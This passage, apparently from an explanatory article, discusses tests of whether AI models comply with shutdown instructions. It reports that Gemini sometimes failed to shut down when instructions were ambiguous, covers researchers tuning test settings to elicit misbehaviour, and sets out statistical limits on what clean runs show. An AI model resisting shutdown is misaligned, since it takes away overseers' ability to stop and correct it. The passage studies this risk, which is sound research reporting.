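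Google DeepMind's researchers accept this point. They describe the shutdown results as evidence of accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Clearer instructions and safer defaults may reduce that risk, whereas a model that knowingly works against its users might need different training or closer supervision.

An ambiguous test can also exaggerate the risk. In many of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, a doubt that is less likely to arise in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their settings and had to modify them to produce some. Rates found this way don't show how common the behaviour is outside the test.

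Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs with the clearest instructions. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses.
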